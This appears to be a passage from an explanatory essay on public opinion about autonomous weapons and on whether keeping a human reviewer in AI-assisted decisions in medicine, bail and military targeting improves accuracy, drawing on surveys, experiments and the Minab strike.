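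People can be wrong about their own reasons, as the shoppers were who chose the stockings on the right and denied that position had influenced them. A respondent who dislikes killer robots on instinct may pick "a moral line" because it is the closest description on the list. But the experiment doesn't prove that the moral answers in the polls were insincere. About 40% of Ipsos' respondents endorsed the moral line, and about a third of the Americans refused the much safer drone, so it is possible that most people who endorse the line would also refuse the drone. Researchers would have to ask the same people both questions to find out.

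### Moral convictions about outcomes

Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, argue that how firmly people hold their views on autonomous weapons depends on two things. One is whether the view is a moral conviction. The other is whether it concerns the weapon's inherent characteristics or the outcomes of using it. This gives four kinds of reasoning, for which the examples here are invented:

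| | Concerns the weapon itself | Concerns outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Moral conviction | A machine should never kill a person. | It is wrong to use a weapon that kills more civilians. |
| No moral conviction | I find the idea of an armed robot unpleasant. | It would probably break down and waste money. |

A moral objection to autonomous weapons can depend on facts about accuracy, though people often assume it can't. Someone who opposes them out of a deep conviction that armies must protect civilians ought to support them, with equal conviction, if the weapons turn out to protect civilians better. In two large American surveys, Horowitz and Maxey found that moral conviction was common, that opponents had varied reasons, and that some people's attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians.

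That fits the drone experiment well. It also means that the 66% in Ipsos' polls may include people with quite different views, since someone could hold that "machines should not be allowed to kill" on principle or because they strongly believe machines would kill the wrong people.

### Other countries and other military uses

Americans judging a strike on terrorists might be unusually willing to trust a drone. For *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues therefore ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, and varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target, although Chinese participants were more supportive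 overall. The type of enemy made no significant difference.

The pattern isn't limited to Americans or to terrorists. One Japanese study found even less preference for human control. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that the study's participants wanted to avoid civilian casualties more than military ones but showed no significant preference for remote-controlled weapons over fully autonomous ones.

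People also distinguish between lethal and non-lethal military uses of AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries. The survey described lethal and non-lethal uses at three levels of autonomy: the AI advised a human, acted with a human in the loop or acted autonomously. Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as the AI became more autonomous. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in all nine countries, including China.

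Jungherr and colleagues also measured whether people rejected lethal decisions by machines on principle. Those who did were less likely to support fully autonomous lethal force, but this objection was only weakly related to their views on military AI in general. The best predictor of general support was the belief that AI is beneficial, followed by willingness to see one's country use military force. People who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may regard military AI as a strategic necessity, which would fit the American polls about rivals.

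The survey varied how lethal and how autonomous the AI was, but not how accurate it was, so it does not show why people like autonomous killing least. They may object to it in itself, or they may expect machines to make the worst mistakes when killing autonomously.

### Public conscience or leading questions

The argument over how to measure opinion matters because of a provision in the laws of war called the Martens Clause. It first appeared in the Hague Convention of 1899, and states included a version in the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions. Under the clause, people in cases no treaty covers are still protected by established custom, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". In 2012, Human Rights Watch cited the clause in its case for banning autonomous weapons. On this argument, if the weapons violate the public conscience, they may already be unlawful,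 or states at least have a strong reason to prohibit them.

In a 2013 survey described in *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that about 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons, as did a majority of military personnel. Three years later, the political scientist Michael Horowitz published an experiment on how support varied with the way the weapons were described. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, 61% supported them when told they would protect American soldiers and work better than the alternatives, but only 41% did when told they were offensive and no more effective. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that public opposition put the weapons in conflict with the Martens Clause.

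In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience*, Carpenter (2016) made three objections to Horowitz's descriptions. They led people towards the answer, whereas a neutral question reveals what people really think. They were one-sided, mentioning protected troops and effective weapons but never dead civilians, malfunctions or a greater risk of war. Her main objection was that they measured when people will set their conscience aside for practical benefits, when the point of a conscience is to limit what people do for such benefits. In her own survey, participants had explained their answers in their own words. Most supporters wanted to protect their country's forces, while opponents tended to cite moral principles.

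In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons*, Horowitz (2016) replied that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He had shown that opposition depends on context, and he thought that anyone who speaks for humanity's conscience should need strong evidence. People know little about autonomous weapons, so their answers to a neutral question may reflect a passing reaction that will change once politicians and campaigners start to argue. Because Carpenter had already shown that people were opposed, Horowitz left out a description in which the weapons were worse than the alternatives, expecting it only to increase their opposition. He also pointed out that no question is completely neutral.

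*How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance* (2015) warns that emotive wording, and wording that makes a robot sound human, can bias answers to questions about autonomous weapons. The term "killer robot" is emotive and also makes the weapon sound human. Asking about a particular use can also produce misleading answers if the aim is to learn what people think of the technology itself.

Carpenter seems right that wanting to save one's own soldiers isn't a dictate of conscience, at least when saving them may harm foreign civilians. In a comment on Horowitz's reply, she added that commanders are supposed to weigh military necessity against humanitarian concerns under the laws of war, and that he had mentioned only necessity in his questions.

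This objection does not apply to the drone experiment, because both drones kept the troops safe and the information concerned the danger to civilians. People who switched to the autonomous drone did so for a humanitarian reason, and a public conscience that takes civilian deaths seriously is bound to respond to that. The design was still one-sided in the way that Carpenter criticised, because no group was told that the autonomous drone was more dangerous. However, 93% chose the pilot by default, so support for the autonomous drone had little room to fall.

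Carpenter compares autonomous weapons with torture. She notes that a majority of Americans opposed torture even when surveys described situations that favoured it, and she takes this as a sign of a real moral barrier. By that test, there is no such barrier against autonomous drones, since a majority chose the autonomous drone when it was only somewhat safer. The comparison isn't exact, because people who disliked both drones eventually had to pick one. But campaigners who rely on the Martens Clause would be unwise to base their case on polls that leave out accuracy, because the same public might demand the weapons if they improved.

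Lawyers also disagree about what the clause means, and it may not refer to opinion polls. On a modest reading, it only confirms that general principles of law still apply to matters that treaties don't cover.

### What a majority can establish

A large majority can be good evidence about a question of fact if people judge it independently. Most people's views on how often an autonomous weapon would hit the wrong target come from the same films and news stories, so their errors are correlated. The formula for the number of independent votes on a panel shows how much this matters. If the correlation between any two people's errors were only 0.1, the 20,505 people in Ipsos' last poll would be worth

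20,505 / (1 + 20,504 × 0.1) ≈ 10

independent judges. A few tests of the actual weapon would be better evidence.

Majority support also doesn't make something right. A reader commenting on Carpenter's article quoted a well-known study of attitudes to nuclear weapons. Its participants considered how to destroy a laboratory in Syria. A nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed as a conventional one, but would kill 25,000 civilians instead of 100. In this scenario, 52% were willing to approve the nuclear strike. Few people would conclude that it was therefore permissible, and those who cite majorities against autonomous weapons should be equally cautious.

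Surveys can show what people value and how they trade one value against another, which helps reveal whether a preference for humans rests on a mistake. Someone who prefers the pilot because they expect fewer civilian deaths holds a belief that evidence can correct. If they change their mind when they see the evidence, they were never biased. Someone who prefers the pilot only when the risks are equal is consistent, and their choice adds no risk. Someone who prefers the pilot even when the machine is much safer can also be consistent, but has to accept that more civilians will die.

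The drone experiment didn't ask these last participants whether they accepted that, or how many deaths would be too many. It would have been more informative to ask everyone how much safer the machine had to be before they would choose it. *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment that researchers from Cologne and Harvard registered for May 2026, comes close to this. The researchers planned to ask about 1,500 Americans what level of performance would make them willing to hand decisions to an AI, with autonomous weapons and AI judges as examples.

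Democratic governments also have a reason to respect public opinion whether or not the public is right. An army acts in its citizens' name, and they may refuse to have a machine kill people in their name. That gives them some claim to decide which weapons it uses, and perhaps to pay more or take more risks themselves to keep a human in charge.

The claim is weaker when other people take the risks. The Americans in the drone experiment were choosing for Nigerian villagers, who had no say. A 2015 survey by the Open Roboethics Institute, which *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* also reports, is unusual in asking people to imagine being attacked themselves. When their own country was fighting, 71% wanted it to use weapons remotely operated by humans instead of autonomous ones. When they imagined being attacked, 60% still preferred the remotely operated kind, but the question didn't specify which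 kind was more likely to hit them by mistake.

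## Whether keeping a human in the decision achieves its purpose

Most Americans in the Quinnipiac poll wanted both an AI and a human to read a medical scan, even if the AI was more accurate. Hospitals, courts and armies have mostly adopted the same compromise, keeping a human in the loop. People hope the human will add independent judgment, accountability and reasons to the AI's accuracy.

### How good a reviewer has to be

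Suppose that the organisation in the running example has someone review all 1,000 of the AI's decisions. The reviewer catches half of the AI's errors but wrongly overturns 5% of its correct decisions. The AI makes 60 errors on average and gets 940 cases right, so the number of errors after review is

60 × 0.5 + 940 × 0.05 = 77.

This reviewer leaves 95% of the correct decisions alone but still adds a net 17 errors. Review reduces errors only if the reviewer overturns fewer than 30 of the 940 correct decisions, or about 3.2%. This is harder to achieve when the AI is more accurate. If the AI made only ten errors, a reviewer who caught half of them would have to overturn less than about 0.5% of its correct decisions.

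Review does make a mass failure less severe, because if the AI has the shared flaw, the reviewer cuts its errors from 600 to 320. Under the earlier formula, in which X errors do X + kX² units of harm, the reviewed AI does less harm than the AI alone when k exceeds about 0.0023. For any value of k, the reviewed AI does less harm than the people working alone. An organisation that fears a mass failure therefore has a good reason to add this reviewer, but no good reason to go back to using people alone.

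Counting the overrides would help even more, because the reviewer would overturn about 7% of a sound system's decisions and 32% of a flawed one's. The organisation could soon tell that something was wrong and switch the system off. All this assumes that the reviewer still catches half the errors when the system is flawed, but whatever causes the AI's errors may also mislead the reviewer.

### People and AI working together

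*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, the pairs performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

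People working with an AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone when the people were better at the task (an effect size of 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (0.54). One set of experiments showed both patterns with AIs that were 73% accurate. People judging whether hotel reviews were real or fake were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still below the AI's accuracy. With photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

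This weakens the case for the compromise, because people are most tempted to add a human when the AI is better, and the pair then tends to do worse than the AI alone. Pairs fell short by 0.27 on tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, as most decisions about bail, diagnosis or targets do. They did better at creating content such as text or images, where they may have outperformed both people alone and AI alone.

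The pattern holds for newer AI. For *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents collected 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. Human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35, though only 171 results allowed the second comparison. The agents may have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only small samples. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) is one exception to the average, reporting that radiologists and an AI each became more accurate with the other's help.

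*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that helps explain why pairing people with AI often disappoints. In it, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The standard for accuracy was the combined judgment of five experienced chest specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history did, and the AI had no access to it, so the radiologists had useful information to add.

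The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before the X-ray is read. A radiologist sees a shadow and raises the estimate to 70%, and the AI also estimates 70% because of the same shadow. The right estimate is still about 70%, but someone who treats the two estimates as independent will multiply the odds (7/3 × 7/3) and arrive at 84%.

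Seeing the AI's predictions helped radiologists when the AI was confident but made their decisions worse when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid mistakes in using the predictions, most cases should be decided by a radiologist alone or by the AI alone, and few by a radiologist who has seen the AI's prediction.

### The judges who beat the algorithm

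In a study of bail judges in a large eastern US city, most judges made decisions worse by overriding an algorithm, but a minority made them better (Angelova et al., *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, NBER, 2024). Between October 2016 and March 2020, the judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of those to detain one.

An override isn't necessarily a mistake, since the judge may accept more risk than the algorithm's designers did. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, they estimated how many would have missed court or been rearrested if the algorithm had chosen which 80% to release. On average, the rate of such misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the algorithm.

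The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm had much the same politics, demographics and experience as the others, but were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups used the facts available to the algorithm in similar ways, but differed in how they used other facts. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also released fewer people after hearing the case of an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

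Some people can improve on an algorithm's decisions. A court could let only judges with a proven record of doing so override the algorithm, or train the rest to look at the facts that the better judges use. But a defendant who can't choose the judge will probably get one whose overrides do more harm than good.

### Agreeing with a machine that is wrong

The judges overrode the algorithm too readily. People can also make the opposite mistake, called automation bias, and defer to an AI too readily, which makes human oversight weakest when the AI is wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more errors of this kind when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An AI's accuracy may therefore make its reviewers less alert.

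*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing what they believed was an AI's rating. The researchers deliberately made that rating wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the supposed AI rating was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. If the reviewer in the running example caught 19.8% of the AI's errors, review would help only if they wrongly overturned less than about 1.3% of the AI's correct decisions.

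When a person and an AI make the same mistake, the AI hasn't necessarily caused the person's mistake. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without an AI, at least four weeks apart. With the AI, they agreed with its wrong diagnoses 93 times. In 81 of these cases, the same pathologist was also wrong without it, so the AI turned a right answer into a wrong one at most 12 times. That is reassuring about automation bias, but it also means that people and AI often fail on the same cases, where human review can't correct the AI's mistakes.

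Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how experience with AI affects reliance on it. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants could then change their answer, usually after receiving advice from an AI or a human analyst that was right or wrong at random. After advice from an AI, about 20% of those who knew least about AI switched, compared with 25% of those with a moderate background in AI and 16% of those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion to AI among novices, automation bias among people who know a little, and better judgment among people who know a lot.

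The curve is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because it includes people who switched to the right answer as well as people who switched to the wrong one. Participants also got only 53% of the practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice.

In 2025, 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point did the same task. Kahn and colleagues estimate that the cadets followed the AI's wrong advice in the easier rounds about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets also, sensibly, switched almost twice as often when they read that their adviser had undergone extensive testing. Their training may explain these results, but the public had taken part three years earlier and the groups differed in other ways.

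### Approving targets in war

The cadets were not at war and had to identify only ten aircraft. An officer in a war may have to approve far more targets, because armies use AI largely to find targets faster. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people using the American targeting system Maven could match the performance of a unit that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If each unit had to approve 1,000 targets in a day and everyone worked for 12 hours, the larger unit could spend 24 hours of human work on each target, and the smaller one about 14 minutes.

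On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN mission reported 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime. Bloomberg reported that the AI system Maven had recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. If he is right, having a human make the final decision did not prevent the strike.

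The Pentagon hasn't published its inquiry into the Minab school strike. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises Bloomberg's account of the inquiry, which lists flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, describes the basic problem as a military record that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed.

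If this is right, approving the strike more slowly might not have prevented it. An officer who checks a recommendation against the record behind it will usually find that the two agree. Petrov could doubt the Soviet warning system because he had other evidence, including radar that showed nothing. A reviewer in a targeting unit also needs other evidence, such as a new photograph of the building.

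People can make this mistake without AI. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because intelligence officers had mistaken it for a Yugoslav military agency. Reviewers missed the error because their databases still had the embassy at its old address. So the Minab strike doesn't show that human analysts would have done better, though a larger team might have had time to look for recent images. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that the American command responsible for the region has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The AI could catch such errors if it compares old records with new evidence.

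The rules that reviewers follow can matter as much as their attention. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that identified suspected fighters in Gaza, suggested that officers had only seconds to approve each target. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably inaccurate, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders chose to require. If commanders accept weak evidence, a conscientious officer with plenty of time will still approve mistaken targets.

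Overruling the machine can also be deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the USS Vincennes' combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and shot the plane down, killing 290 people.

### Someone to answer and someone to explain

Keeping a human in the decision provides somebody to hold responsible, but that responsibility can change how the human uses the AI. A judge who releases a defendant against an algorithm's advice will look reckless if the defendant commits a crime, while a judge who followed the advice can blame the algorithm. Albright, an economist, compared bail cases with and without an algorithm's recommendation. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, which fits the idea that the recommendations made mistakes less damaging for the judges.

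Public pressure on judges doesn't seem to make them use algorithms better. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before standing for re-election, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Defendants' rate of misconduct hardly changed, and some apparently went to jail because their cases came up just before an election.

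A reviewer who lacks the time, information or authority to refuse a recommendation is a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Reviewers also need their own reasons for a decision, because someone who signs whatever the AI recommends can't explain the decision any better than the AI can.

Human decision-makers also don't always listen. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges generally decided from a written report before the bail hearing. The hearing lasted less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked the defendant nothing. A defendant who wanted a human judge so they could tell their side of the story would have gained very little. Similarly, an officer who approves a list of targets without thinking about who is there doesn't meet the demand that a person consider each decision to kill.

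### Dividing the work differently

A human can contribute more by judging a case before seeing the AI's recommendation. Suppose a person and the AI in the running example decide every case separately, and a second person settles their disagreements without knowing who made which decision. If everyone's errors are independent, the person and the AI will both be wrong in about six cases. They will disagree in 148, and the second person will get about 15 of those wrong, for a total of about 21 errors.

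People could instead hear only appeals. Suppose that half of those who receive a wrong decision appeal, along with 5% of those who receive a correct one. The reviewer from the start of this section would hear about 77 appeals, correct 15 errors and introduce about two, leaving 47 errors. The same reviewer added errors overall when checking every decision, but reduces them here because a far larger share of the appealed decisions are wrong.

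| Arrangement | Human judgments needed | Average errors | Errors if the AI has the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| AI alone | 0 | 60 | 600 |
| A person reviews every recommendation | 1,000 | 77 | 320 |
| A person and the AI decide separately | 1,148 | 21 | 118 |
| The AI decides and people hear appeals | 77 | 47 | 451 |

Separate decisions are the most accurate but need more human work than using people alone. The figure of 21 is also optimistic, since people and AI tend to find the same cases hard, as the pathologists did. Appeals need little human work, but they do little against a mass failure, and they work only if the person affected knows that something is wrong and can still act. A refused borrower can appeal, but a patient wrongly told that they are healthy may not know to, and an appeal comes too late for the victim of an air strike.

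People could also decide only the cases where the AI is unsure. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested this in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) by having participants judge whether statements were true. The best arrangement let the AI decide when it was confident and gave the rest to people. Showing those people the AI's assessment barely improved accuracy. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the researchers estimate that the best division of work would be negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide every case.

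A flawed system may be confident when it is wrong, and then nobody will see its errors, so the organisation should have people check a random sample of the confident decisions too. Withholding doubtful advice from people also has a drawback. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that showing clinicians only some of an AI's output reduced the harm from automation bias but led them to miss more cases.

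People can also set the rules and leave individual cases to the machine, as when a hospital decides what risk of death is too high for an operation. People still make the value judgment, and it is clear who must defend it. This won't satisfy someone who wants a person to consider each case.

Some of the demand for control is easy to meet. In experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and limiting the adjustment to two percentile points hardly reduced this effect. A two-point adjustment can add at most two points of error, so an organisation can gain people's cooperation while keeping any loss of accuracy small and predictable. A yes-or-no decision can't be adjusted slightly, but an organisation could limit the number of overrides. A reviewer allowed ten overrides per 1,000 cases can add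 at most ten errors, and might save the overrides for cases as clear as Meehl's broken leg.

### What European law requires

Since May 2018, the GDPR has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an automated credit score can itself count as a solely automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A lender therefore can't avoid the rule by giving the final decision to a clerk who simply follows the score.

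The AI Act goes further for high-risk systems, requiring their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The European Commission's proposed postponement would delay these duties until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 until as late as August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

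The public-policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms, and argued in 2022 that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. Telling a reviewer to beware of automation bias, for example, doesn't give the reviewer any new evidence about the case. Green also argued that the promise of oversight makes governments more comfortable using algorithms they shouldn't use at all.

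The better judges and the brain tumour results suggest that Green's first criticism doesn't hold everywhere, but his remedy allows for exceptions. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review both. Under this rule, the organisation in the running example would have to test whether its reviewers wrongly overturned fewer than 3.2% of correct decisions before promising patients that a human checks every case.
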